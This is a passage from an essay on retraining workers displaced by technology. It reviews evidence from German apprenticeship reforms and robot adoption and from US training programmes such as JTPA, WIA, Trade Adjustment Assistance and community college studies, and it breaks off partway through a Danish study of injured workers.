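Apprenticeships teach the technology of their time, which can later change, as machine tools did in the 1980s. German machinists had made precision metal parts on separate manual machines for drilling, turning and milling. Then computer numerical control (CNC) spread through the industry, and a single machine running a program could do all three. In 1987 Germany rewrote the machinists' curriculum. New apprentices had to spend at least eight weeks learning to write and correct CNC programs and another 26 weeks on non-manual machines, and their final examination included making a part on a CNC machine. The first apprentices trained under the new curriculum qualified in early 1991.

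*The Shelf Life of Incumbent Workers during Accelerating Technological Change* (Janssen and Mohrenweiser, 2018) compares 9,075 machinists who qualified under the old rules between 1984 and 1989 with metal mechanics who trained in the same firms and qualified in the same years, but who assembled parts and did not use CNC machines. The two groups' earnings moved almost identically until 1991. After that the machinists fell behind and had not caught up by 2010, when the records end. On average, their daily wages were about 3% lower than they would otherwise have been. The loss was about 5% for those who qualified in 1984 and 2% for those who qualified in 1989, some of whom may already have learned CNC at work.

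The machinists' risk of unemployment in a given year rose by at most two percentage points, and only temporarily. But they were 10 points less likely to stay in their occupation, and even those who remained with the firm that trained them often moved to other work there. They were also five points less likely to gain the certificate that leads to a foreman's job, a large drop given that only 16% ever gained one. In total they lost about 70% of a year's earnings. For comparison, Janssen and Mohrenweiser cite an estimate that American workers who lose their jobs in mass layoffs lose between 171% and 250% of a year's earnings.

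It is surprising that people in their twenties did not learn CNC, since they had decades to recover the cost. Janssen and Mohrenweiser suggest that a long course would have required them to give up too much in wages and family time, and that firms found it cheaper to hire new graduates than to retrain existing staff. They infer this from how long the losses lasted, and had no data on who took courses.

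The study attributes the losses to competition from the new graduates. Machinists who qualified after the reform did not fall behind the mechanics, so the occupation as a whole was not in decline. However, CNC machines were becoming standard in the same years, and they would have made manual skills less valuable even if no apprentice had learned to program them. Governments need to know which cause matters more, because if competition caused most of the losses, modernising the training of newcomers harms existing workers unless they can get the same training. The study also cannot show whether general schooling would have protected the machinists, because the mechanics had served apprenticeships too.

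### Robots and the workers already in the factory

German factory workers seem to have coped better with industrial robots. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) compared 402 German districts between 1994 and 2014. Robot counts existed only for whole industries, so the paper estimated each district's exposure from the industries it had in 1994. Districts that built cars were the most exposed, because carmakers added more than 100 robots per thousand workers. A boom in one German industry could have affected both its robots and its jobs, so the paper also based its estimates on robot installations by industry in other rich countries.

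German districts more exposed to robots lost factory jobs but gained about as many in services, so total employment was roughly unchanged. *Adjusting to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2018), in slides for an earlier version of the study, put the loss at two factory jobs per robot.

On the whole, existing factory workers did not lose out. Where there were more robots, they stayed longer with the same employer, and many moved to a new occupation in the same plant, typically one with better pay and less routine work. But those who had to leave their plant lost substantial earnings. Most of the adjustment fell on young people, because factories hired fewer of them and more started out in services. In districts more exposed to robots, young people also became more likely to choose college over vocational training, which may leave them better off in the long run.

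Retraining within firms probably helped the existing workers. The 2018 slides mention it, along with laws that make dismissals expensive. Job losses in manufacturing were concentrated in places with weaker unions, which suggests that employers found new work for people partly because they could not easily dismiss them. But the records list each person's occupation and not the courses they took, so how much training helped is unknown.

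The robot study is also evidence that people with occupational training can adapt. In the average district in 1994, 80% of workers had vocational training and 8% had a degree, so most of those who changed jobs inside their plants had probably been apprentices. Dauth and colleagues also found that robots affected workers with and without higher education similarly. How well people adapted seems to have depended more on whether their employer kept them than on their kind of education.

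### How quickly training rules can change

CNC was an unusually large change for one occupation. Salomons and colleagues studied the effects of 365 revisions to German training rules across many occupations. Apprentices who trained under new rules earned up to 3.3% more in their first five years of work than those who trained just before the change, relative to occupations whose rules stayed the same. In the occupations most exposed to new technology, the gain was more than 5%.

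Five years after a revision, the daily wages of older workers in the same occupations were lower by 2.2% at ages 35–44, 3.3% at 45–54 and 9.7% at 55–65. Unlike the machinists, workers aged 24–34 did not lose pay, but they changed occupation more often. When Salomons and colleagues allowed for each occupation's exposure to new technology, the loss for the oldest group shrank only to 7.5%. This supports the idea that competition from newly trained entrants causes much of the loss, though the study's patent-based measure of technology is rough.

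The two causes may be impossible to separate completely, because new apprentices can bring new technology into a firm. Companies whose apprentices trained under revised rules invested 7% more in the first year and 13% more in the second. Lipowski, who studies Germany's trainee shortage, argues that trainees learn new skills more easily than existing staff, so firms that can't find any may put off buying new equipment.

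Between 1976 and 2021, the training of German apprentices became much less focused on routine tasks. About two-thirds of this shift came from changes to the training rules within occupations, and the rest came from trainees choosing different occupations. But the rules are rarely revised. An occupation's rules have a 3.8% chance of changing in a given year, which amounts to one revision about every 26 years. For an occupation whose exposure to technology is one standard deviation above average, it is about one every 20 years.

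Salomons and colleagues argue that progress in AI makes it more urgent to retrain people already in work. Their wage data end in 2018, before generative AI, but the timetable they describe suggests how slowly apprenticeships would respond. Revising an apprenticeship takes about a year and a half from the formal proposal to the new law. If a revision had begun when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, it would have reached new apprentices in the autumn of 2024, and the first of them would finish a three-year course in 2027. People who had already qualified would have to learn the new skills some other way.

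## Public retraining in the United States since 1962

The United States has never had an apprenticeship system on the German scale, and the federal government has mostly helped adults who need a new trade by paying for courses that last weeks or months. Congress has redesigned these programmes four times since 1962. Large national randomised trials tested two of the designs, so the evidence on how the courses affected participants is unusually good.

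### From the 1962 Act to the present system

President Kennedy signed the Manpower Development and Training Act (MDTA) when many Americans feared that automation would put experienced workers out of a job for good. The act was meant to help people who lacked "the skills required by our constantly changing economy" (quoted in Jacobs). About 1.9 million people took part between 1963 and 1972. Men typically trained as machine shop workers, car mechanics or welders, and women for clerical and administrative jobs. Some of this training lost value when computers later took over much of the routine work in machine shops and offices.

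Orley Ashenfelter discovered the pre-training dip in earnings now named after him while studying people who took MDTA classes in 1964. He estimated in 1978 that the classes raised men's earnings by $150 to $500 a year at first, and by perhaps half as much five years later. Women gained $300 to $600 a year, with no sign of fading. (A dollar then bought about ten times as much as it does now.) Trainees were not randomly assigned, and the ranges are wide largely because the estimates depend on whether the dip was temporary or permanent.

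By the time those results appeared, the programme had moved away from the people Congress designed it for. Unemployment fell in the mid-1960s, fear of automation receded, and officials turned to poor people with little work experience. Most participants in public retraining still have low incomes, so the American evidence is mainly about people who never had a good job rather than people who lost one to automation.

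In 1973 the Comprehensive Employment and Training Act shifted the emphasis from courses to jobs. It placed poor people, students and the long-term unemployed in subsidised entry-level posts at public agencies and nonprofit organisations, according to Windfall Trust's *AI & the Retraining Challenge*. The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982 ended the public jobs and paid local organisations to train the most disadvantaged, with oversight from councils that included members from local business. In 1997 JTPA services cost about $3,000 per participant, much less than a year of school, so it was unrealistic to expect them to transform a career.

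The Workforce Investment Act (WIA) of 1998 opened basic services such as job listings and careers advice to everyone, whatever their income. People usually had to try cheaper services before training, and those who still qualified got a voucher for an approved course. The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), which replaced WIA in 2015, dropped that requirement and gave employers a larger role. It kept WIA's two separate budgets for adults, one mainly for people with low earnings and the other for displaced workers, called "dislocated workers" in the law.

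The training people receive under WIOA varies considerably by state. Just under half of trainees nationally receive classroom training, but Jacobs reports that the share ranges from 14% in one state to 96% in another. Trainees most often go into health care and transport. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) used records from 2017 to 2023 and found that few trainees move into work that is less exposed to automation.

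### The JTPA trial

Starting in 1987, the National JTPA Study randomly assigned more than 20,000 applicants in 16 areas. About two-thirds could enter the programme, and the rest could not for 18 months. Depending on the person, the programme might offer classes, subsidised training with an employer, or help looking for work.

Over the next 30 months, adult women with an offer earned $1,176 more than women without one, a gain of about 10%. That is roughly $470 a year, or $1,200 a year in today's money. Adult men gained $978, or about 5%, though this estimate is less certain. Only about 64% of the women with an offer enrolled, so if the offer did nothing for the others, those who enrolled gained about $1,840 on average. The researchers detected no gain for young people, and Congress soon cut most of the budget for them.

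Jacobs's description of the trial as showing no significant improvement in employment or earnings understates the results of the first 30 months, at least for women. Even the Heritage Foundation's *Federal Job Training Fails Again* records some gains for adult women. His description fits the later years better. The General Accounting Office, the audit agency of Congress, followed the same people for five years and found that the differences between the groups were by then too small to distinguish from chance.

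The control group could not enter JTPA but could still train at a community college or through a charity. In 2000, James Heckman and colleagues examined applicants for whom staff had recommended classroom training. Roughly half to three-fifths of those with a JTPA offer took such training, as did roughly a quarter to two-fifths of those without one. The trial therefore compared JTPA courses partly with no course and partly with courses from other providers. A small difference in outcomes between the groups could mean that training does little, or that JTPA did little to increase the amount of training people got.

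The small difference is still the right measure for a government deciding whether to keep JTPA, because the alternatives would remain if the programme closed, but it should not be used to judge whether classroom training works.

### Why studies of the Workforce Investment Act disagree

Congress wanted an evaluation of the Workforce Investment Act (WIA) by 2005. According to the Heritage Foundation, the government awarded the contract only when President George W. Bush was about to leave office. Kenneth Fortson and colleagues published the 30-month results in 2017, two years after the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act had replaced WIA.

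Fortson and colleagues improved on one aspect of the JTPA study's design by selecting areas at random, ending up with 28. The 16 areas in the JTPA study had volunteered. Fortson and colleagues assigned jobseekers to three groups. The first could use only the basic services, the second could also get individual help from a counsellor, and the third could get both and apply for a training voucher. Comparing the last two groups gives the effect of offering money for training in addition to the other services.

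Individual counselling raised employment and earnings, but the offer of training money did not, at least within 30 months. Jacobs rightly calls this evidence inconclusive. Many people without a voucher again found a course elsewhere, which makes any effect of training harder to detect. If the voucher raised the share of people in training by only ten percentage points, and a course raised pay by $3,000 a year, the average difference between the groups would be $300 a year. That is very hard to distinguish from zero when individual earnings vary by tens of thousands of dollars. Lock-in adds to the problem, since someone who spent a year in class had at most 18 months left in which to show a benefit.

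Matched comparisons gave more favorable results for disadvantaged adults. Economists compared people who trained under WIA with people who had registered for its services but did not train, over three years. Trainees funded from the budget for disadvantaged adults had clearly higher employment and earnings, but displaced workers showed no such gain. A separate comparison across 12 states, cited in The Nation's *When Workplace Training Programs Actually Hinder Workers*, put the benefit of WIA at about $2,400 a year for women and $1,700 for men.

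These results can all be true. The matched comparisons estimate the effect of training, compared with no training, on people who take it, whereas the trial estimates what a voucher adds when other courses are available. The six extra months may also matter, since that is long enough for some trainees to start recovering the earnings they gave up. But selection bias could also explain part of the gap if the trainees were more motivated to begin with.

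That is not reason enough to dismiss the matched studies. A review for the U.S. Department of Labor's *What's Known About the Effects of Publicly Funded Employment and Training Programs* series of evaluations found that trials and non-experimental studies reach broadly similar conclusions, though the non-experimental estimates vary more. Greater motivation among trainees also does not easily explain the result for displaced workers, because it would have made their courses look better than they were. Displaced workers do, however, give up more earnings while in class, because they could often have returned to a reasonably paid job instead.

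### Fifty-six trials together

In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, published a review of the whole American record. David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Maxim Massenkoff, an economist at the company, combined 56 randomised studies in a meta-analysis, a statistical average of the studies' results. An AI developer has an interest in how people judge the remedies for job losses. But the conclusion is inconvenient for the company, because Roodman and Massenkoff think existing programmes would fall short if AI displaced workers on a large scale.

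The review covered stand-alone training programmes but not apprenticeships, community colleges or vocational tracks in high schools. Work Shift, a news service on education and employment, reports that most trainees were young or poor and were preparing for jobs such as nursing aide, welder or IT support technician. The average course took six months. The researchers used Claude, an AI model, to extract each programme's results and features from the original studies.

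According to Anthropic, offering someone a place raised their chance of employment by two to three percentage points and their earnings by roughly $1,000 a year, at a cost of about $13,000. Work Shift, using the review's full text, gives gains of about two points and $800. The difference may partly come from which years are averaged. The Stochastic Parrot's *The Programs That Work Screen Out Four in Five Applicants* (2026), an AI-written summary of the review, reports an employment gain of 2.8 points in the second year and 1.7 points in the third to fifth years.

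The effects varied widely between programmes. Job Corps, a large federal programme for disadvantaged young people, had essentially no effect, while a few programmes designed with employers in one industry produced gains several times the average.

An employment gain of two or three percentage points is small compared with the problem governments would want retraining to solve. If a million people are offered retraining and employment among them rises by 2.5 points, 25,000 more of them have a job. The American labour force has about 170 million people, so cutting the unemployment rate by one percentage point would mean finding work for 1.7 million, which would take 68 million offers at this rate. Roodman and Massenkoff similarly write that the effects "would not leave a dent" in persistently high unemployment.

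### When the money comes back

At first sight, a course that costs $13,000 and raises earnings by $1,000 a year pays for itself in 13 years. But money that arrives in ten years is worth less than money today, because today's money could earn a return in the meantime. Economists allow for this by discounting. At a rate of 3% a year, the value today of a gain of $1,000 a year for n years is

$1,000 × (1 − 1.03⁻ⁿ) ÷ 0.03

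This reaches $13,000 when n is 16.7, or about 17 years. The result depends on the size of the gain, and even more on whether it lasts.

| Gain in the first year | What happens to it later | Years to cover $13,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Stays the same | 17 |
| $800 | Stays the same | 23 |
| $1,000 | Shrinks by 2% a year | 21 |
| $1,000 | Shrinks by 5% a year | Never |

In the last row, the gains total at most $12,500, however long the trainee works. Few of the trials followed people for close to 17 years, so any estimate of whether the average programme pays for itself depends on a guess about earnings after the data end. A displaced worker of 55, unlike a trainee of 22, is unlikely to have 17 working years left.

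The cost is also uncertain. Anthropic compares the $13,000 with the gain per person offered a place, but Work Shift describes it as the cost per participant. If Work Shift is right, and a quarter of the people offered a place never turn up, the cost per offer is $9,750, which a steady gain of $1,000 a year covers in about 12 years.

Roodman and Massenkoff count the extra tax that trainees pay and the benefits they stop claiming, and find that the government recovers more than half of what it spends. They judge that the programmes roughly break even for society as a whole.

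A hypothetical example shows how both statements can be true. A trainee's course costs the government $13,000 and raises her discounted lifetime earnings by $14,000. (The Stochastic Parrot gives $14,146 as the review's average for ordinary training programmes.) She pays $4,000 of this in extra tax and loses $3,500 in benefits, so she is $6,500 better off. The government recovers $7,500, leaving it with a net cost of $5,500. For society as a whole, the taxes and benefits cancel out because they only transfer money between the trainee and the government. Society therefore gains $14,000 in earnings at a cost of $13,000, a surplus of $1,000.

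On these numbers, the average programme is a reasonable way to help poor people. It provides $6,500 to someone who needs it at a net cost of $5,500, whereas a cash grant of the same size would cost at least $6,500. It is less impressive as a response to automation, because $6,500 over a lifetime is far less than a displaced worker typically loses.

### Other countries and longer follow-up

Programmes in other countries have done better in the longer run. Card, Kluve and Weber (2015), in *What Works?*, summarised more than 200 studies of active labour market programmes, which include training, help with job search, subsidised jobs and pressure on the unemployed to look for work. Employment rose by 1 to 3 percentage points within a year of the end of the programme, by 3 to 5 points after one to two years, and by 5 to 12 points after more than two years.

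The benefits grew most for programmes that build skills, which is consistent with lock-in hiding them at first. Help with job search works quickly and then adds little. Subsidised public jobs, the approach of the 1973 American law, had small or even negative effects. This evidence suggests that a trial that stops after 30 months may make a course look ineffective because it ends just before the benefits appear.

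Yet in the American trials, the employment gain seems to shrink after the second year. Several differences could explain this. Most of the studies Card and colleagues used had no random assignment, and if trainees were already more employable, their advantage might show only once they finished the course and began competing for jobs. Many of the programmes were also European, and some European courses for the unemployed last a year or more and lead to a full occupational qualification. A six-month nursing aide course gives trainees less to build on. I don't expect current American programmes to achieve the 5 to 12 points.

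The Inter-American Development Bank's review, *The Effectiveness of Adult Retraining* (2022), is closer to the American average. It covers 40 programmes that taught skills to unemployed workers, and includes only trials and strong natural experiments or similar designs. The chance of finding a job rose by 2.6 percentage points, and wages by 0.08 of a standard deviation. If annual pay in a group has a standard deviation of $15,000, the wage gain is $1,200 a year. The review does not show whether effects grow or fade, because it averages each programme's results over all the dates at which researchers measured them.

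### When a trainee takes someone else's job

All these averages cover only trainees, so they miss any crowding out. Bruno Crépon and colleagues published the best-known test for crowding out in 2013. They worked with the French employment service, which was paying private firms to give intensive job-search help to unemployed young people with at least two years of higher education.

The researchers held two lotteries. The first set the share of eligible jobseekers in each of 235 local areas who would receive an offer: none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all. The second selected the individuals within each area. The researchers could then compare people without an offer whose neighbours were getting help with people in areas where nobody was. If the programme simply created jobs, both groups should have done equally well.

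After eight months, people offered help were more likely to have a stable job than people in the same area who were not. But part of that gain was a loss to those not offered help, who did worse than their counterparts in areas with no programme. The harm was greatest where jobs were scarce and where graduates competed mainly with one another. The advantage for those who got help also faded, and Crépon and colleagues concluded that the programme had very little net benefit.

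Training could displace fewer other job seekers than the job-search help offered by the French programme. A newly trained welder may fill a post that an employer could not otherwise fill, whereas better interview technique mostly changes who gets the post. There is some evidence that training also displaces other job seekers. In 2014 Marc Ferracci, Grégory Jolivet and Gerard van den Berg studied French courses for the unemployed and found that a course helped each trainee less in places where a larger share of the unemployed were taking one. Their study did not assign places by lottery, so its evidence is weaker than Crépon's.

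Even modest crowding out would change the American cost-benefit results. If a quarter of the hypothetical trainee's $14,000 gain came from jobs that other people would have had, society would gain $10,500 at a cost of $13,000. In France, crowding out was worst when there were few vacancies and many similar people competing for them. A government would face the same conditions if automation eliminated many jobs in one occupation in a short time.

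Small trials can miss a programme's effects on the wider labour market. Fifty new nursing aides make no difference to wages or vacancies in a big city, but 5,000 might. *What Works at Scale?* finds that most of the American programmes with recent randomised trials were small, concentrated in the most populous cities, and tested on people who were not a random sample of those they might serve. The trial results are therefore a poor guide to how retraining would work in a small town whose main employer had automated.

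### Short courses and Workforce Pell

Federal policy has lately moved towards even shorter training. Community colleges teach millions of people in noncredit courses, which do not count towards a degree and often prepare students for a single job or licence, such as driving a lorry. In 2025 Peter Riley Bahr and Rooney Columbus used Texas records to estimate that noncredit occupational courses raised earnings by an average of about $2,000 a year, or roughly 4%, two years after the course, with large differences between fields.

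That is twice Roodman and Massenkoff's average, for courses that generally take less time. But the two numbers are not directly comparable, because the Texan estimate is for people who took a course and Roodman and Massenkoff's is for everyone offered training. Many noncredit students also already have jobs, and may take a course because a promotion or new position depends on it. Bahr and Columbus could compare a student's earnings before and after the course, but they had no lottery to remove that kind of selection.

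Until recently most such students could not get a Pell grant, the main federal grant for students from poorer families, because a programme normally had to last at least 15 weeks and 600 hours. A July 2025 law created Workforce Pell, which from July 2026 extends the grants to programmes of 8 to 15 weeks with at least 150 hours of teaching. State governors decide which programmes meet local demand. At least 70% of students must finish, and at least 70% must find work. Tuition may not exceed the typical graduate's earnings minus 150% of the federal poverty line.

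These rules should exclude the worst courses, but none measures the effect of a course. In 2025 the earnings threshold for a single person was $23,475, so a college whose graduates earned $30,000 could charge up to $6,525, even if they had earned $30,000 before they enrolled. The job-placement rule has the same weakness. Jacobs notes that 70% of participants in the core WIOA programmes had jobs some months after leaving in 2023, and nobody knows how many would have been employed anyway.

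In an experiment that began in 2012, the Department of Education offered Pell grants for short occupational programmes to randomly chosen students who would not otherwise have qualified. The offer increased the share of students who enrolled in a programme and the share who finished one, but a later follow-up found no clear gain in employment or earnings.

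## Long courses for workers who cannot return to their old job

In American trials, public training raised earnings by roughly $1,000 a year on average. That is useful to someone on a low wage but does little for a person who has lost a well-paid job after 20 years. To earn as much again, she may have to enter a new occupation, which can take a year or more of study. The best evidence on courses of this length comes from studies of American factory workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition, unemployed people who enrolled at American colleges, and Danish workers who could no longer do manual work after an accident.

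### How much displaced workers lose

Long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in the early 1980s still earned about 25% less than expected five years later, according to *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 2005). Most of the loss came from lower pay in the next job, which unemployment benefits do not replace, and the rest came from the months without work.

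The loss grows with the time someone has spent with an employer. In Washington State, people who lost jobs they had held for one and a half to three years earned about 10% less four years later. The drop was 23% for those with three to six years of service and about 30% for those with more. Experienced workers have more specific skills to lose. Many firms also fill their better jobs by promoting from within, so a former supervisor may have to start again near the bottom elsewhere. In Pennsylvania, factory workers who had to leave manufacturing lost twice as much as those who found another factory job. White-collar workers tend to lose about half as much as blue-collar workers.

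Jacobson and colleagues use a simple example to show how much education it would take to make good such a loss. A worker's pay falls from $30,000 to $25,000 a year. Ordinary schooling earns a return of about 7% a year after inflation, so raising her pay by $5,000 would take an investment of

$5,000 ÷ 0.07 = $71,000

Twenty months of training for one worker might cost about $70,000, made up of $30,000 for the course and about $40,000 in lost wages. Public programmes have typically spent about a tenth as much per worker.

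The example is optimistic for older workers because it assumes the extra $5,000 a year lasts forever. If she has only 15 working years left, the extra pay is worth about $45,500 today at the same 7%, and a course costing $71,000 would leave her worse off. Workers with long careers behind them tend to lose the most from displacement, and they have the least time to recover the cost of a long course.

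### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) was the main American programme offering long courses to displaced workers. Congress created it in 1962 for people who lost their jobs because of freer trade, but the rules were so strict that the government approved none of the first 26 applications. Congress loosened the rules in 1974.

Workers qualified as a group, by plant. At least three workers, their employer, a union or a state career centre filed a petition about the plant (Hyman, 2018, *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*). An investigator at the Department of Labor then decided whether imports or a move of production abroad had caused the job losses. From 2002, plants that supplied or bought from such firms could also qualify. If the investigator approved the petition, everyone who lost a job at the plant within a three-year window could claim.

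The programme paid for up to three years of training, at a median of $7,500 a year. During training, participants could also draw extended unemployment benefits, at a median of $15,000 a year. Most took occupational courses, and only 18% went to community colleges or similar programmes that lead to a credential. Between 2001 and 2007 they most often trained as computer operators, office clerks, transcribing-machine operators, medical assistants and nursing aides, and several of these were themselves routine office jobs.

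### Two opposite verdicts on the programme

*Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012), a large study for the Department of Labor, compares participants from 26 states who lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006 with matched manufacturing workers from the same areas who were claiming unemployment benefits. Over four years, participants spent an average of 49 weeks in education or training, against 6 weeks for the comparison group. About 51% of participants gained a credential, compared with 21% of the comparison group.

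The courses had not raised participants' earnings by the fourth year. That year, participants earned about $3,300 less than the comparison group and worked two fewer weeks (33 versus 35). Younger participants had caught up by then, but older ones were still behind. Only 37% of those who took occupational training were working in the field they had trained for. The share was above half for those who trained for production, transport or health care practitioner jobs, and about a third for those who trained for office or health care support jobs.

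Hyman found a much more favourable result using a method closer to a lottery. Supervisors gave each petition to one of several investigators, and some investigators approved far more petitions than others. Suppose two similar factories in the same industry close, and one petition goes to a lenient investigator and the other to a strict one. Workers from the first factory are then more likely to get help. Because the workers could not choose their investigator, a later difference in earnings between such groups should come from the programme.

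He followed about 300,000 workers in 24 states and the District of Columbia. Those whose petitions succeeded gave up roughly $10,000 in earnings at first, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers whose petitions failed. A third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. But the yearly gain shrank and had disappeared by the tenth year.

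This fade-out occurred only in states where training was short. Hyman suggests that short courses taught skills that soon went out of date. That is plausible, but states were not randomly assigned to pay for longer courses, so those that did may have differed in other ways.

The direction of Hyman's result is easier to trust than its size. The $50,000 is an effect of the offer, and Schochet and colleagues estimate that only 25% to 45% of eligible workers took part. If 45% took part and approval did nothing for the others, each participant gained

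$50,000 ÷ 0.45 = $111,000

over ten years, which is a great deal for a year or two of training. Hyman limited his sample to workers who were likely to train, so the true share may have been higher and the gain per participant smaller.

### Why the two studies disagree

The 2007–2009 recession probably explains part of the difference. Many participants in the national evaluation finished their courses when few employers were hiring, whereas most of the comparison group had gone back to work before the recession. Hyman's records cover two decades, with good years as well as bad ones.

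Selection bias may also have made the programme look worse than it was. People who expected to find a good job soon had little reason to sign up for a long course, and the records used for matching would not show their optimism. As a check, Schochet and colleagues compared participants with people who had used up their unemployment benefits. In this comparison, participants were more likely to have a job at the end of the four years, and their earnings were no lower. But it overstates the programme's effect, because the comparison group leaves out everyone who found work quickly without training. The true effect on these participants may lie between the two results.

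Hyman's longer follow-up does not fully explain why the two studies' results differ. The gains Hyman found were large early on and then faded, so a four-year study should have caught some of them. Their findings on moving also differ. In areas with high unemployment, Hyman found that approval made workers about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another area and 28 points more likely to change industry. Schochet and colleagues found hardly any effect on moving.

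Even with the favourable result, Hyman estimates the programme's rate of return at only 0% to 9.1% a year. He considers this a minimum, partly because his estimate includes people who never trained and partly because some trainees would otherwise have claimed disability benefits. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) reports that the national evaluation led to a much worse estimate, a net cost to society of $53,802 per participant. That estimate excludes any gains after the study ended.

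TAA also reached few of the people it was meant for. As many as two million Americans lost their jobs to Chinese competition in the early and mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, the programme covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training. Some waited months or years for help because the government first had to establish why they had lost their jobs. A similar programme for workers displaced by AI would face the same difficulty, because an employer that adopts new software may also be cutting costs or losing customers.

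### Wage insurance and the end of the programme

In 2009 TAA gained a permanent form of wage insurance for workers over 50. Those who took a lower-paid job could receive up to $10,000 towards the gap between their old wage and the new one. This gave them more reason to accept a lower-paid job quickly instead of holding out for one like their last.

Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive tested wage insurance by comparing workers just above the age limit with workers just below it. Equitable Growth reports that it raised the chance of having a job by 8% to 17% in the first two years, but the effect then faded to nothing. Total earnings over four years rose by $18,000. The government got back more than it spent, even before counting any savings on programmes such as disability insurance.

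These results fit what Jacobson and colleagues had long argued, that cash is often better than a course for people late in their careers who still have skills employers want. A 58-year-old machinist cannot recover the cost of a two-year course before he retires, but he may be able to start a new job next month. However, wage insurance does not prepare him for a better job, and it does not help someone who cannot find work.

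Congress let TAA lapse in 2022. The program now serves only workers whose petitions were approved before the lapse, and the Trump administration has proposed closing it. The United States has no replacement open to workers newly displaced by trade, and it has never had a similar program for workers displaced by automation.

### Displaced workers at community college in Washington State

Many displaced workers enrol at a local college without going through a special programme. Jacobson and colleagues studied 65,000 people in Washington State who lost their jobs between 1990 and 1994. About 15% completed at least one community college course around that time. On average, these students earned credits worth 0.6 of an academic year, and very few finished a degree or certificate.

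A full year of credits raised earnings by about 9% for men and 13% for women. A year of quantitative courses, whether academic or vocational, raised men's earnings by 14% and women's by 29%, but there was little evidence that less quantitative courses raised earnings. Those courses made up about half of the men's credits and nearly two-thirds of the women's.

A year of courses raised the earnings of workers aged 35 or over almost as much as those of younger workers, by about 7% for men and 10% for women. For older men, a year of quantitative courses raised earnings by about 10%. This is good evidence that people in mid-career can learn skills that employers will pay for, but a single year recovers only a small part of a large pay cut. If a man's pay has dropped from $40,000 to $28,000, a 7% gain restores $1,960, or about a sixth of what he lost. The 10% gain from quantitative courses would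 restore $2,800, less than a quarter.

Whether a year at college was a good investment depends on lock-in, the earnings workers lost because they were studying. Jacobson and colleagues found that young full-time students earned 60% less than similar workers, and older ones 75% less. But some may have gone to college because they could not find a job, in which case they lost little by studying. The returns per dollar in the table are calculated by counting half of the difference in earnings as a cost of studying. The rates of return are given as ranges, with the full difference counted at the low end and none of it at the high end.

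| Displaced workers | Return to the student per dollar | Return to society per dollar | Society's annual rate of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 35 | $3.88 | $2.04 | 7.1–12.6% |
| Men 35 and over | $2.27 | $1.34 | 3.9–10.8% |
| Women under 35 | $4.52 | $2.04 | 7.6–12.0% |
| Women 35 and over | $3.05 | $1.49 | 5.5–11.0% |

Students do better than society because taxpayers cover most of the cost of the courses. The figures for older workers assume that they will work another 22 years, which Jacobson and colleagues say is probably too long. They also warn against assuming that a larger subsidy would produce the same returns. The people who enrol now are probably those who expect to gain most, and a larger subsidy would bring in others who expect less.

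### Unemployed students in Ohio

A newer study, Leung and Pei's *Further Education During Unemployment* (2020), covers people in Ohio who claimed unemployment benefits between 2004 and 2011. Nearly 88,000 enrolled at a public college or technical centre within two years, accounting for only 4.4% of all claims. Three-quarters of these students went to community colleges, and about 26% of the students gained a degree or other credential within four years of enrolling.

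Leung and Pei matched each student with someone of the same sex who had lost a job in the same quarter and had similar earnings, both before the job loss and between the job loss and the student's enrolment. They also matched factory workers only with factory workers. They first tested the method on data from the JTPA trial, comparing applicants whom the lottery had kept out of the programme with eligible people who never applied. Neither group received the training, so a reliable method should find no difference in their later earnings. Among people with a recent work record, matching on past earnings found almost no difference. The method that Jacobson and colleagues had used in Washington did less well.

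For about two years the Ohio students earned less than their matches, because of lock-in. In the third and fourth years they earned $387 (about 7%) more per quarter. Nearly all of the gain came from working more weeks, since weekly pay was about the same in both groups. Neither group had regained its earlier earnings.

The gains came from people who changed industry. Women moved mainly into health care, and men into health care and construction. The number of extra workers in these industries roughly matched the number who had taken related courses, so the courses probably helped them get jobs there. Former factory workers gained only 4% in the third and fourth years, compared with 9% for others. They had suffered larger losses to begin with, and their lock-in lasted longer.

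The Ohio results also help to explain TAA's poor results in the national evaluation. Students who had lost their jobs in 2006 or 2007 had gained nothing by the third and fourth years, when they were looking for work in or just after the recession. For those who lost their jobs between 2009 and 2011, the gain was 8% to 12%. Leung and Pei followed the students who had enrolled by September 2007 into the tenth year, when they earned 16% more than their matches. The national evaluation followed people who lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006 for four years, so it could easily have ended before any gains appeared.

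The gains grew over ten years in Ohio but disappeared in Hyman's study. Most TAA trainees took vocational courses shorter than a college degree, and the skills they learned may have gone out of date sooner. But many Ohio students also took only a few courses. The matched comparison also cannot rule out that the Ohio students were more determined than the people who did not enroll.

On average, Ohio students recovered their own costs nine years after enrolling. Society, which also paid the subsidies, recovered its costs after 15 years. By that measure, society would recover the public money spent on a typical 55-year-old student when she was 70.

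### Danish degrees after an accident at work

The largest gains from a long course appear in *Changing Tracks* (Humlum, Munch and Plato, 2025), a Danish study of people who had suffered a lasting physical injury at work. The typical case was a 43-year-old man with a vocational certificate and a steady full-time job. Injured workers had earned the same as colleagues in their occupation before the accident, but they earned about 40% less afterwards, and the loss persisted.

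Some injured workers went to university and did well. To measure the effect of their degrees without selection bias, Humlum and colleagues used a difference in Danish admission rules. A carpentry certificate gives direct entry to a bachelor's degree in construction architecture. A landscape gardening certificate takes about as long to earn but gives no direct entry to any degree, so an injured gardener would first have to spend three years in high school.

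People choose these certificates at about 16, on average 27 years before the accident, so few can have had an injury in mind. The researchers weighted the workers without direct entry so that the group resembled those with it in age, sex, health, schooling and occupation. With these weights, the two groups spent about the same time in hospital after their accidents.

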